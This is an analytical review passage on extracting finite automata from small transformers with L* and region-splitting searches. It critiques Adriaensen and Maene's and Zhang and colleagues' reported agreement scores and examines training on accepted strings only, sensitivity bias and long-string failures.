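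The equivalence query that follows may not test much longer strings, because the parallel walk of Weiss and colleagues expands each region only once. On its first pass for Parity, the walk finds that ε and 1 share a region but correspond to different states of the proposed automaton, so it splits the region. If the vectors of the next few prefixes fall into the correct regions, "even" or "odd", the walk ends and the program accepts the proposal without trying a long string. The result is the correct automaton for Parity, and it matches the transformer on 99.6% of the test strings if the transformer has learned Parity that well. This can happen even if the recurrent imitation is no better than chance on strings of ten symbols or more.

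This explanation requires no bug in the code, and it is easy to believe that the stand-in failed, because parity is hard to learn by gradual improvement. A network that tracks all but one of the symbols still has no information about the label of a random string. An RNN may well label only the shortest strings correctly. It could also have gotten those five labels right by luck, but this is less likely, since a network that labels strings at random would do so with probability 1/32.

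Another possibility is that the labels and the states came from different networks. tech-srl's code allows this, because the function that labels whole strings is separate from the function that updates the state. If a programmer connects the first to the transformer and the second to the stand-in, L* fills its observation table with the transformer's labels. The DFA can then match the transformer even if the stand-in doesn't.

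In such an arrangement, the walk would read the label of each prefix from the stand-in's state. If the stand-in mislabels a prefix that the proposal labels as the transformer does, the walk would return that prefix as a counterexample. L* would then look up the string, get a label that matches its proposal, and change nothing. The search could return the same false counterexample repeatedly until the time limit, when the program returns the latest proposal. For Parity, that proposal would be correct.

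The extraction could conceivably also have stopped at a one-state automaton. If the stand-in gives ε, 0 and 1 the same label, L* proposes a single state. No region can then correspond to two different states, so the walk accepts after three strings, unless the program has starting examples with both labels to check. A one-state DFA gives every string the same label, so it could reach 99.6% agreement only if the transformer gave nearly all test strings that same label. The transformer would then not have learned Parity, and the high agreement would be worthless. But it is hard to see why the stand-in would score 49.9% in that case, since a nearly constant label is easy to imitate.

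Finally, the 49.9% itself could be wrong, for instance if the evaluation prepared the strings differently for the two networks.

The first two accounts fit the numbers best, and one can use the code that Zhang and colleagues released to decide between them, by checking which network answers the membership queries and by comparing the stand-in's labels with the transformer's at each string length. If the first account is right, the labels should agree on the shortest strings, and agreement should fall to chance as the strings get slightly longer.

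Whichever account is correct, high agreement between the DFA and the transformer (the third rate in the table) does not prove that the imitation worked or that anything in the stand-in's states resembles the transformer's. It can also reflect how simple the language is. For Parity, errors disappear along the chain from transformer to stand-in to DFA instead of adding up as one would expect, because L* always looks for a small automaton that fits the answers so far, and the smallest one that fits five answers happens to be right.

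### Whether the stand-in is necessary

Adriaensen and Maene object that a DFA extracted this way describes the stand-in rather than the transformer, and they consider the stand-in unnecessary. The first objection is correct if the stand-in answers the membership queries. The original method guarantees that every state and every counterexample rests on the network's own labels, but in this case the guarantee holds for the stand-in and not for the transformer. If the DFA accepts a string outside the language, the mistake may come from the transformer or from the stand-in, and one has to run the transformer on the string anyway to find out which.

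L* may still extract the wrong automaton when the stand-in agrees with the transformer on 99% of a test set. The algorithm builds its queries by joining prefixes and suffixes from its table, and many of these strings may look unlike anything in the stand-in's training set. It also treats each answer as exact, so one wrong label can add a state. If the stand-in matches the transformer on 99% of queries and its errors are independent, the chance that every answer is correct is 87% for the 14 queries in the earlier example and less than 1% for 500 queries. These numbers are only a rough guide because real errors cluster.

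The second part of the objection is about transitions. Adriaensen and Maene rerun the transformer on the whole string after each new symbol, so they can carry out every step of the parallel walk without a recurrent imitation of the transformer.

A transformer may have too few distinct final vectors to match the states of the minimal automaton, as with the language in which the third symbol from the end is 1, and the refinement then never finishes. In the stand-in, *g* computes each state from only the previous state and the current symbol, so a stand-in that labels every string of that language correctly must keep eight groups of prefixes apart. Its states form a proper automaton that the search can divide. The drawback is that some of the information in them came from the imitation's training, not from the transformer's classification vector.

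This is an advantage for the search, but it doesn't require the stand-in to decide any labels. One could use its states to look for strings on which the proposed DFA might be wrong, and let the transformer answer all membership queries and check every candidate counterexample before L* receives it. A poor stand-in would then make the search miss counterexamples but could not put false labels into the table. The DFA would describe the transformer, at least on the strings the learner had tried, and the remaining question would be whether the stand-in finds counterexamples that a simpler search misses. Comparing the DFA's final agreement with the transformer cannot show this for a language like Parity, where L* needs no counterexamples. A better test would use languages whose first proposals are wrong and count how many errors each search finds in the same time.

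## Extraction directly from final-layer activations

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) run the method of Weiss and colleagues directly on the transformer, without a stand-in. The paper has two versions with different experiments. Adriaensen and Maene presented the first, *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, at an ICML workshop in 2024. The September 2025 rewrite has the new title, new training data and new test measures.

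### The vector that stands for a state

The method needs one vector per prefix. Adriaensen and Maene use the activations at the last position just before the output layer. They chose these because the transformer computes a label from them in the same way that the recurrent networks of Weiss and colleagues compute one from the state vector. Both apply one affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) and then a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. This last step corresponds to a Moore machine's output function γ.

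The transition function δ is harder to locate, since a transformer has no update that it applies after every symbol. Adriaensen and Maene argue that it computes the *generalised* transition function δ̂ instead, which takes a state and a whole string:

- δ̂(*q*, ε) = *q*
- δ̂(*q*, *as*) = δ̂(δ(*q*, *a*), *s*), where *a* is a symbol and *s* the rest of the string

An automaton computes δ̂(*q*₀, *s*) by applying δ once for each symbol of the string *s*. A transformer maps *s* to a vector for that state in one pass. It can do this because attention lets every earlier symbol affect the vector at the last position.

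Zhang and colleagues trained their stand-in because they thought transformers lack the clear state-based behaviour of recurrent networks. Adriaensen and Maene reply that a transformer must simulate a state to recognise a regular language. This is correct for a transformer that has learned to name the state, but one that only accepts or rejects needs to compute only γ(δ̂(*q*₀, *s*)), which can carry much less information than the state. For example, the toy model for "the third symbol from the end is 1" recognises an eight-state language with four different last vectors. The argument therefore supports using final-layer activations when the training labels tell all states apart, but leaves other cases open.

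Even with state labels, the vectors need not behave like the states of an automaton. The transformer recomputes its answer from the whole string, so it can mislabel *s* and then label *sa* correctly, which implies a transition that the target automaton does not have. This cannot happen if all the labels are right.

### One automaton under three sets of labels

D1, the language of balanced brackets nested no deeper than one, makes the differences between the training tasks easy to see. Here 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it, so the language consists of ε, 01, 0101 and so on. The target machine has a balanced state A, a state B with one open bracket, and a garbage state G. The tasks label these states as follows:

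| State | State prediction | Membership prediction | Next-character prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | accept | 101 |
| B | B | reject | 010 |
| G | G | reject | 000 |

The three bits in the last column show whether 0, 1 and the end of the string are valid next. State A allows only an opening bracket or the end of the string, state B allows only a closing bracket, and the garbage state allows nothing.

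An extraction method for Moore machines can work with any of these labellings, whereas a method for DFAs covers only membership prediction.

For D1, each of the three states has a different next-character label, so the labels contain as much information as the state names. In other languages, states can share a label. For example, if brackets may nest three deep, the states for one and two open brackets both have the label 110, and only a longer continuation distinguishes them.

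L* runs as it does for DFAs, but with output labels instead of yes-or-no answers. Adriaensen and Maene rely on Moerman's proof for a more general class of machines to show that this variant is correct.

The choice of task affects whether L* needs a counterexample. With state labels or next-character labels for D1, L* finds the target machine after seven queries, just as it does with state labels for "strings that start with 1". With membership labels, 0 and 1 both get "reject". The table is closed and consistent after five queries, and L* proposes a two-state machine in which 0 and 1 lead to the same state. Since this machine accepts 01, which is in the language, it also wrongly accepts 11. L* needs a counterexample such as 11 to separate B from G.

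In state prediction generally, if the alphabet is binary, the target has *n* states and the transformer labels the queried strings correctly, L* reaches the target with 2*n* + 1 queries and no counterexamples. State prediction is thus the easiest case for the learner, and Adriaensen and Maene used it to test whether their method is faithful. In the workshop version, they left direct membership prediction to future work and expected it to be harder.

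### The setup of the 2025 experiments

The transformers in the 2025 version are tiny, with a single layer, vectors of 16 numbers, four attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel) and a feed-forward network of width 64. Rotary positional encodings convey the order of the symbols by rotating the vectors that attention compares through an angle that grows with position. Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers for each language, from different random starting points.

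The training set for each language has 10,000 strings of length 32, and the validation and test sets each have 1,000 strings of length 100. Training stops when the validation loss has not improved for five passes through the training data. Because performance on strings of length 100 decides when training ends, the test at that length isn't a pure test of generalisation to unfamiliar lengths.

Uniformly random strings would be a poor training set for a language like D1. Half of them start with 1 and go straight to the garbage state, and most of the others soon follow. Adriaensen and Maene therefore generate strings by walking through the target machine with a bias towards states that the walk has visited less often. If *c*(*q*) is the number of visits to state *q* so far, the walk in state *q* picks the symbol 0 with probability

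*c*(δ(*q*, 1)) / [*c*(δ(*q*, 0)) + *c*(δ(*q*, 1))].

The walk becomes more likely to choose 0 the more often it has reached the state that the symbol 1 leads to. This keeps strings out of the garbage state for longer, but they cannot leave it once they enter.

Adriaensen and Maene call their transformers encoder-only, which usually means that every position can attend to the whole string, as in BERT. But they also train on the labels of all prefixes, which implies a causal mask that stops positions from attending to later ones. The mask makes no difference to extraction from a one-layer model, because the program submits each prefix as a separate string and reads the last position, which can attend to every symbol either way. It does matter for the test scores, because without it the predicted label at position 20 of a test string could depend on the 80 symbols that follow, and the average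 correct length would not measure how the model treats prefixes.

The extraction follows Weiss and colleagues closely. Adriaensen and Maene keep the first split on up to ten coordinates, which was already drastic and is much more so here because the vectors have only 16. They give the learner all eight strings of length three as starting examples and set the time limit to 30 seconds.

### Seventeen target machines in eighteen runs

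The 2025 version reports state-prediction results for seven languages, including Parity, where the transformers failed to generalise. Two of the other six are grid languages. In a grid language, a walker on a row of squares moves one square left or right with each symbol, but stays put if the move would take it past either end. The label is the walker's current square.

| Language | Accuracy | Agreement of machine | Correct length of transformer | Correct length of machine | Seconds per run | Target recovered |
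|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 0.10–0.13 | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 0.15, 0.19, time-out | 2 of 3 |
| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 0.15–0.16 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 0.950 | 0.950 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 0.17–0.21 | 3 of 3 |
| D1 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 0.19–0.25 | 3 of 3 |
| D2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.22–0.30 | 3 of 3 |

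Accuracy is the share of the last ten positions of the test strings that the transformer labels correctly. Agreement is the share of those positions where the extracted machine predicts the transformer's label. Average correct length is the mean length before the first mistake. Its first column compares the transformer with the target machine, and its second compares the extracted machine with the transformer. The maximum is 101 because the models also label the beginning-of-sequence symbol. All figures are averages over three runs.

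The program recovered the target machine in 17 of 18 runs, taking at most 0.3 seconds each time. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds a small and faithful automaton when the transformer has learned its language even for strings much longer than those the search checks.

### Why the matching columns are not evidence

The accuracy and agreement columns are identical, and the two columns of correct length differ in only one row. For the five languages where all three runs recovered the target machine, the columns have to match whatever the transformer does at length 100, because comparing the transformer with the extracted machine is the same calculation as comparing it with the target. These matches are therefore not strong support for the extraction.

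The workshop version reports a more extreme case on the three-square grid, where the extraction returned the target machine every time. On strings of length 1,000, the transformers had an F1 score of 0.503 against the target, so the extracted machines also scored 0.503 for agreement with the transformers. This F1 score combines false and missed predictions for each label and weights the labels by how common they are.

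Adriaensen and Maene give two reasons why an extracted machine can differ from the target: the transformer may have learned something else, or the machine may describe the transformer badly. They add that whenever the program returns the exact target, all the mistakes are due to the transformer. This is true of mistakes about the language, but the target machine is then not a faithful description of the transformer, because it leaves those mistakes out. In the 2025 version, the average correct length for the three-square grid is 77.1 out of 101, so the extracted machine predicts a label wrongly in at least 23% of the test strings.

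Only the failed run on "starts with 1" gives a comparison whose result does not follow from the definitions. In that run, the program ran out of time and returned a large machine different from the target. The other two runs contribute equally to both columns, so one can work out how this machine did. At the last ten positions, it predicted the transformer exactly as often as the target machine would have. Its average correct length was only about 1.1 symbols greater, so the extra states barely improved its predictions.

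Adriaensen and Maene attribute the low accuracy in the same row to a single transformer that failed to learn the language, but one failure could not lower the average that much. If the other two transformers had been perfect, the average would be at least 0.667, above the reported average, even if the third had got every label wrong. If the third got half of them right, the other two averaged about 0.725. So at least one transformer that labelled many long strings wrongly still yielded the correct three-state machine.

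The recovered machines show at least that the transformers labelled the strings in L*'s table correctly, because L* built the machines from those labels without any knowledge of the target. For targets of two to four states, L* needs between five and nine such strings, none longer than three symbols, and all of them appear many times in the training data as prefixes of longer strings. The parallel walk then found no disagreement on the further prefixes it tried. A stricter test of faithfulness would need transformers that have learned a small automaton other than the target, as often happens when the training set contains only accepted strings. If L* recovered that automaton instead of the target, the machine's structure must have come from the transformer.

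The size of the test is also in doubt. Before rounding, every average correct length in the results table is a multiple of 1/24, and every accuracy is a multiple of 1/240. This would always happen with averages over three runs of eight strings each, but almost never with three runs of 1,000. Splitting 1,000 strings into batches of 32, the batch size used in training, leaves a final batch of exactly eight. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation kept only the scores from that last batch. If so, a perfect score for one transformer is weak evidence, since a model that makes mistakes on 31% of strings would still get all eight right about one time in twenty.

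### How D2 can score 1.000 with an average correct length of 45

For D2, the language of balanced brackets nested at most two deep, the transformers labelled the last ten positions perfectly, but on average they made their first mistake less than halfway through the string. They must therefore have made a mistake on more than half of the test strings.

The garbage state explains most of this. The sampling rule delays a string's entry into it, but nearly every string gets there within 100 symbols. Let *v* and *g* be the average numbers of visits per string to depth one and to the garbage state. At depths zero and two, one symbol leads to garbage and the other to depth one, and the rule sends the string to garbage with probability *v*/(*v* + *g*). The string therefore returns to depth one about *g*/*v* times before it enters the garbage state, so *v* ≈ *g*/*v*, or *v*² ≈ *g*. It spends roughly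 2*v* symbols outside the garbage state, so *g* ≈ 100 − 2*v*. Solving these gives *v* ≈ 9 and *g* ≈ 82. The chance of entering the garbage state is then about one in ten at every second symbol, so fewer than 1% of strings are still outside it after 90 symbols.

A model that predicted "garbage" for every string would therefore score over 99% on the last ten positions. The accuracy column is almost uninformative for D2, and also for D1 and "only ones", whose strings also end up in a garbage state. Only the grid languages have no such state.

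The average correct length, by contrast, counts from the start of the string and stops at the first mistake, even if all later labels are right. A likely kind of mistake appears in the workshop version, where one transformer trained on D2 began to confuse the correct states with the garbage state at position 13 of the balanced string 0101…01, well within the training length of 32. In a typical test string, such an error would end once the string really fell into the garbage state, because the label "garbage" would then be correct for the rest of the string.

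Errors of this kind are enough to produce the reported numbers. Suppose a model labels the first nine symbols correctly and then outputs "garbage" for every later one. By the rough calculation above, about 41% of test strings have already reached the garbage state by then, so they contain no mistake and each counts as 101. The other 59% count as about nine, which makes the average 47, close to the reported 45. Accuracy on the last ten positions is still above 99%. The real transformers may have failed in a less orderly way, since we can't tell from the average where the mistakes were.

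### Do the activations contain the states?

The workshop version also looks at the final-layer vectors directly, which gives evidence that does not depend on matching labels. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors, gives these vectors the same length, so they differ only in direction. If the transformer represents a state in this layer, the vectors for all prefixes that lead to that state should point in roughly the same direction.

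To check this, Adriaensen and Maene took the shortest prefix that reaches a given state and appended many strings that return the machine to that state. They measured the cosine similarity between each resulting vector and the vectors' average, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. They did this for the transformer that generalised best on each language.

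The average similarity was above 0.999 in both states for the two-square grid and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the three-square grid, so these vectors form tight groups, as a partition requires. "Starts with 1" also scored above 0.999 in the two states that a string can return to, but the average directions of all three of its states were very similar, so the high score is weaker evidence of separate groups. The labels in that model depend on a small component of the vector, which the support vector machines have to find.

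For D1, the garbage state scored 0.992, but the balanced state scored only 0.774 and the state with one open bracket 0.845. The vectors for these two states pointed in the correct directions for prefixes of up to about ten symbols, then turned towards the direction of the garbage state. A longer search would find these longer prefixes and return them as counterexamples, because the transformer labels them "garbage" and the target machine does not. The D2 extractions of 2025 must have missed counterexamples too, since the program accepted the target machine in all three runs even though more than half of the test strings contained a counterexample.

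## Transformers trained only on accepted strings

An extracted machine is most informative when it differs from the target but still predicts the transformer's behavior. Adriaensen and Maene extracted such machines from transformers trained only on accepted strings. Several of these transformers had learned a different language from the intended one, and a common accuracy measure did not reveal the difference.

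The set-up comes from *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020), which trained small transformers on next-character prediction for 27 languages, using only accepted strings.

### Why the garbage state never appears in training

A transformer that labels every position learns from every prefix of its training strings. If an accepted string begins with *u*, the rest of the string leads from the state of *u* to an accepting state. No string leads from a garbage state to an accepting state, so no prefix of an accepted string reaches a garbage state. The training data therefore contains neither the garbage label nor any string that should get it.

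In a language without a garbage state, leaving out rejected strings makes very little difference. For Parity, adding the right symbol to any string of 31 symbols gives an accepted string of 32, so the prefixes of accepted strings include every shorter string, accepted or not. A sample of 10,000 accepted strings can't cover all the long prefixes, but it contains each of the 1,024 prefixes of length ten about ten times.

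By contrast, "only ones" has a single accepted string of each length, and D1 has one of each even length. For either language, 10,000 accepted strings of length 32 are 10,000 copies of the same string, which has only 33 prefixes.

### The machines without a garbage state

In the 2024 version, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on next-character labels and extracted machines that typically had one state fewer than the target. The garbage state was missing, and the transitions that should have led to it looped back to the state they came from.

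For "only ones", this leaves a single state that loops on both symbols. The state is labeled "1 or the end may follow", so the machine accepts every string.

The target machine for D1 has a balanced state A, a state B with one open bracket, and a garbage state G. A 0 leads from A to B, and a 1 leads back to A. A 1 in A or a 0 in B leads to G. The extracted machine keeps A and B and the transitions between them, but a 1 in A stays in A and a 0 in B stays in B. This is the machine for the grid language with two squares, where 0 is a step to the right and 1 is a step to the left.

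The state of this machine depends only on the last symbol, which may explain why the transformer learned it. In an accepted string of D1, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 the string either continues with 0 or ends, so a model that uses only the current symbol gets every training label right. If it applies the same rule to 00, a string it was never trained on, it gives the second 0 the same label as the first, which corresponds to the self-loop on B.

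The same construction turns D2 into the grid language with three squares. Two of the three transformers trained on D2 gave the same three-state machine, while the machine from the third contained a duplicate of the last state.

### The scores in the 2025 version

The 2025 version repeats the training on accepted strings only and measures the results on strings of length 100 that may enter the garbage state. It again computes accuracy and agreement over only the last ten positions.

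| Language | Accuracy | Agreement of machine | Correct length of transformer | Correct length of machine | Time-outs | Target recovered, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 0.000 | 1.000 | 10.2 | 101.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 0.417 | 1.000 | 42.7 | 101.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 17.0 | 97.0 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D2 | 0.000 | 0.621 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
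| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid, three squares | 0.992 | 0.992 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The grid languages have no garbage state, and their transformers trained only on accepted strings did as well as or better than those trained on mixed data. The transformers for all four languages with a garbage state did worse.

For "only ones", the transformers got all of the last ten labels wrong, yet the small extracted machine predicted the transformers' labels at every position. By the last ten positions, the test strings have reached the garbage state, whose label the transformers never output. The transformers' mistakes begin at about the point where strings enter that state. The reported average correct length is 10.2. If *v* is the average number of labels before a string enters the garbage state, the sampling rule sends a string there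 with probability of about *v*/101 at each step, so *v* ≈ 101/*v*, which gives *v* ≈ 10.

The figures for "starts with 1" also follow from the missing state. The rounding suggests that the averages cover 24 strings. Suppose that ten of them start with 1 and the transformer labels these perfectly, but that in the other 14 it gets only the label before the first symbol right. This gives an accuracy of 10/24 = 0.417 and an average correct length of (10 × 101 + 14 × 1)/24 = 42.7, both of which match the table.

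The entry "2 of 3" for D1 must be a mistake. The transformers' accuracy against the target was 0.000, so a run that returned the target would also have had an agreement of 0.000, but the average agreement was 1.000. Adriaensen and Maene describe the machine for D1 as the target without its garbage state, so the entry probably counts the two runs that returned the machine without that state. If those two machines agreed with their transformers throughout, the machine from the run that timed out had an average correct length of 89.

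All three D2 extractions ran out of time, and the machines they returned predicted only 62% of the transformers' last ten labels. The target would have predicted none of them, so even these unfinished machines described the transformers better. The extractions may have timed out because the accepted strings of D2 fit more than one simple rule. A model can find the current depth by counting brackets or by starting from the last double symbol, since in a valid string 00 always ends at depth two and 11 at depth zero. The rules agree on all valid prefixes but not on 0001, where counting gives depth two and the double-symbol rule gives depth one. A transformer that mixes the two rules may label invalid strings too irregularly for any small automaton to match, so L* would keep adding states.

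The machines extracted for "only ones" and "starts with 1" differ from the targets but fit the transformers perfectly. This makes them better evidence for the extraction method than the 17 targets recovered under mixed training. However, the machines are very simple, and the test was probably small.

### Why sequence accuracy can be perfect for the wrong language

Sequence accuracy combines a model's next-character predictions into one decision per string, accept or reject. A string counts as accepted if the model predicts every symbol in it as valid and allows the string to end after the last one, and as rejected otherwise.

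The string 0011, for example, is not in D1. The target machine passes through A, B, G, G and G, while the two-square grid machine passes through A, B, B, A and A, so their last three labels differ. But both machines are in B after the first 0, where the only valid next symbol is 1. The second 0 is invalid in both, so both reject the string.

The two machines give the same verdict on every string. As long as all symbols are valid, they are in the same state and make the same predictions. If an invalid symbol comes, both have just ruled it out, so both reject the string. If none comes, they also agree on whether the string may end. The grid machine therefore has 100% sequence accuracy for D1 on any test set, including one full of rejected strings. Similarly, a grid with *n* + 1 squares gets a perfect score for brackets nested at most *n* deep.

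The 2024 version shows that the two ways of scoring can give very different results. The transformers trained on "only ones", "starts with 1" and D1 all had a sequence accuracy of 1.000 on accepted strings of about 100 symbols. When Adriaensen and Maene scored the individual labels on random strings, the transformers did worse than a baseline that calls every symbol valid, or barely better, although their sequence accuracy stayed high.

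### What follows for the 2020 results

Bhattamishra and colleagues count a test string as correct only if the model predicts exactly the right set of next symbols at every step. On accepted strings, this is stricter than a single accept-or-reject verdict. But all their test strings are accepted, so none reaches a garbage state.

The reported score for D1 was 100%, both on lengths seen in training and on longer strings. A model that uses only the last symbol would score the same. The training set for this language had only 25 strings, one for each even length up to 50.

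In an appendix they defend the task by arguing that a model that perfectly predicts the valid next symbols can also classify strings, because one can reject a string at its first invalid symbol. This is correct, and their claim about D1 holds in the sense they intended, since the transformer and the rejection rule together recognise D1. However, the rule has to remember that an invalid symbol has occurred, which is what the garbage state does. The transformer itself needs only two states, so the 100% is not evidence that it represents the three-state machine.

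Their argument that character prediction is hard to pass by accident is weaker. They say a model that always gives the same prediction scores close to zero, compared with 50% in balanced classification. But for "only ones", such a model scores 100%, because the same symbols are valid after every prefix of every accepted string. The extracted one-state machine makes this prediction.

The missing garbage state does not explain their negative results, because the models failed to track the depth of D2 even on accepted strings, which do not involve that state. The score was 74.6% on strings of up to 100 symbols, the training range, and 3.1% on strings of up to 200. From such results they conjectured that transformers generalise well only on the simplest level of the star-free languages (those that a regular expression can describe with complement but without repetition). D2 lies one level higher.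 Adriaensen and Maene had more success with D2 in 2024. Their three transformers, trained on strings of length 32, averaged a sequence accuracy of 0.856 at about length 100, and at least one was perfect. The two studies used different position encodings and different measures, so it is unclear which difference matters. Adriaensen and Maene also did not extract machines from the 2020 models, so the claim that those models learned grid languages is inferred from a reproduction with one-layer transformers.

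The training data can also include rejected strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues included them in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) because theorems about recognisers concern machines that accept or reject whole strings. They made about half of their rejected strings by randomly editing a few symbols in accepted ones. Changing a single symbol in the middle of 0101…01 gives a string that still ends in 1, so the two-square grid machine would accept it. Such strings therefore test directly for the garbage state.

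The best of 40 transformers for D1, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, had an accuracy of 0.86 on strings of up to 500. Both kinds of recurrent network reached 1.00. The transformer did worst on strings only one or two edits away from an accepted string. The grid machine's final state would correctly classify all accepted strings, about half of the random rejected ones and hardly any of the edited ones, for an accuracy of roughly 0.63. The best transformer had thus learned something about invalid symbols, but it did not detect them reliably. The 0.86 and the 100% from 2020 are not directly comparable because the models and test lengths differ, but the gap is what one would expect if tests that use only accepted strings leave out the hard part of the language.

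### Do transformers prefer the less sensitive language?

The training data explain why a transformer does not learn the garbage state, but not how it handles strings it was never trained on. To explain this behaviour, Adriaensen and Maene point to a known bias of transformers towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input symbol changes.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this by average sensitivity, which is the number of the *n* possible single-symbol changes to a string of length *n* that would alter its label, averaged over all strings of that length. "Starts with 1" has an average sensitivity of 1, because only the first symbol matters, and Parity has an average sensitivity of *n*. They prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, slight changes to its weights usually produce a much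 less sensitive function. Training is therefore unlikely to converge to the sensitive one.

According to Adriaensen and Maene, the languages learned in place of "only ones", "starts with 1" and D1 are all less sensitive than the intended ones. By Hahn and Rofin's definition, this is false for D1. At length ten, D1 contains one string out of 1,024, so changing a random symbol almost never changes the label, and the average sensitivity is 20/1,024, or about 0.02. In the two-square grid language, changing the last symbol always changes the label, so the average sensitivity is 1.

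The claim does hold for D1 if we consider only accepted strings. Changing any symbol of 0101…01 takes the string out of D1, whereas in the grid language only the last symbol matters. This comparison may be more relevant because the transformers were trained only on accepted strings.

Even so, low sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. A machine that ignores the symbols and alternates between A and B also labels every prefix of every accepted D1 string correctly. Its output depends only on whether the length is even, so its sensitivity is zero, lower than that of the grid language, yet the transformers learned the grid language. This is probably because one attention layer can easily read the current symbol but has difficulty telling even lengths from odd ones. In the 2024 version, transformers trained to tell even lengths from odd ones fitted the training set but failed on longer strings.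 Adriaensen and Maene left the connection with sensitivity to future work.

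## Correct-looking automata and the long strings they miss

An extraction can return exactly the target machine in under a second and still match the transformer's behavior poorly. The clearest cases come from the 2024 version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper, who tested state prediction on strings of up to 1,000 symbols after training on strings of 32. For each language in the table below, all three runs returned the target machine. The table gives that machine's weighted F1 score for agreement with the transformers.

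| Language | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| D1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, two squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Starts with 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Grid, three squares | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Length divisible by 2 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.436 |
| Length divisible by 3 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.264 |

The last two languages use a one-symbol alphabet, so there is only one string of each length. The target machine for "length divisible by 3" is a cycle of three states. The paper's baseline scores work out exactly if every position counts, so the 0.537 includes the 33 positions (0 to 32) that the transformers saw in training. If the transformers labelled these correctly and guessed at the other 68, the machine would match them at (33 + 68/3)/101 = 55% of positions. Agreement beyond the training length is therefore close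 to chance.

At length 1,000 the score is worse than chance. Uniform guesses among three equally common labels would score about 0.33, and a model that always gave the same label would score 0.17. The transformers probably repeat one label over long stretches.

### Where the search stops

For "length divisible by 3", L* queries the strings of length zero to three. If the transformer labels them correctly, the learner proposes the three-state cycle. The parallel walk then starts at ε and follows the only symbol in the alphabet, splitting regions until prefixes whose lengths leave different remainders are in different regions. Once the three-symbol string lands in the same region as ε, the walk ends and the program accepts the proposal without having tried any string longer than three symbols.

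The same limit applies to larger alphabets. The walk expands each region only once, so it reaches a string of *L* symbols only if the string's *L* shorter prefixes, including ε, all fall into different regions. Trying a string of 33 symbols, the first length beyond the training data, therefore requires at least 33 regions. With state labels, resolving a conflict does not add longer strings, because the empty suffix already separates any two states. The first drastic split can create up to 1,024 regions, but if the short prefixes form a few tight groups, most of these regions stay empty and the walk tries only short strings.

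In a recurrent network, the walk can reasonably stop at a region it has already expanded, because prefixes with nearly the same state vector usually behave alike. But in a transformer, even if we know that the vector for length 3 lies next to the vector for length 0, we can infer very little about where the vector for length 36 lies.

### One direction per state

The activations look like states on the strings where the transformer is right. In the grid languages, the vectors for prefixes that lead to the same state lie close to a common mean direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 and above. The "only ones" model shows the same pattern. On strings that returned to the same state after up to 100 further symbols, the average similarity was 0.960 for the accepting state and 0.990 for the garbage state.

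Adriaensen and Maene compare these mean directions with the directions in which the output layer gives each label its highest probability. With two labels, the output layer's directions are exact opposites. With three labels, they lie in one plane, as they would in any model with three labels, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the three scores. For the three-square grid, the mean vectors of the three states also lie in that plane, which is more informative because the space has 16 dimensions. But in "starts with 1", the three mean vectors stick far out of the plane.

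This training task should produce something like one direction per state, because each state has its own label, the output layer picks a label by direction, and training raises the probability of the correct label. The measurements therefore can't distinguish a direction per state from a direction per label.

For the length languages, the common directions exist up to the training length and disappear soon after it.

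### Strings that defeat the best models

Adriaensen and Maene used the target machines to predict where their transformers would fail. For each language they examined the one that generalised best.

For "only ones", the strings 111…1 and 011…1 need different labels but differ only in their first symbol. When the strings are long, a one-layer transformer computes similar vectors for them. The model labels 0 followed by ones correctly until position 54, but from there on it outputs the label for "only ones so far". All three transformers for this language had scored 1.000 on random strings of length 1,000. Such strings contain frequent zeros and almost never have so long a run of ones.

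The model for "starts with 1" also fails on 011…1, but only from position 132. The best "only ones" model fails earlier on this string, yet the average for "only ones" on long random strings is perfect, while the average for "starts with 1" drops to 0.525. This is probably because a random string contains many zeros but only one first symbol.

In the two-square grid, the last symbol alone determines the square. But when a single 1 follows a long run of zeros, the model labels the string as if the 1 were another 0.

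The three-square grid model fails on 0101…01 before position 40. Its activation for this string lies between the directions for the left and middle squares, the only squares where a long alternating string ending in 01 can end. A walker who starts such a stretch on the left square returns to it, while one who starts on either of the other squares finishes in the middle. Changing the second symbol of 0101…01 from 1 to 0 moves the final position from the left square to the middle, however many symbols follow.

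The models for D1 and D2 also fail early on alternating strings, which random tests hardly include.

These strings are all counterexamples to the extracted machines, and the walk could not have reached most of them. To reach the 54-symbol string 011…1, it would need 54 regions, but the vectors of 0, 01, 011 and so on point in nearly the same direction. Most of the failing strings share a pattern that one could search for instead. The search would start with two states of the proposed machine and a string *u* that leads each of them back to itself. It would then append more and more copies of *u* to a prefix for each state and check whether the transformer still distinguishes the two. The string *u* is 1 for "only ones" and 01 for the left and middle squares of the three-square grid. The pattern doesn't fit the two-square grid, where every symbol sends both squares to the same place.

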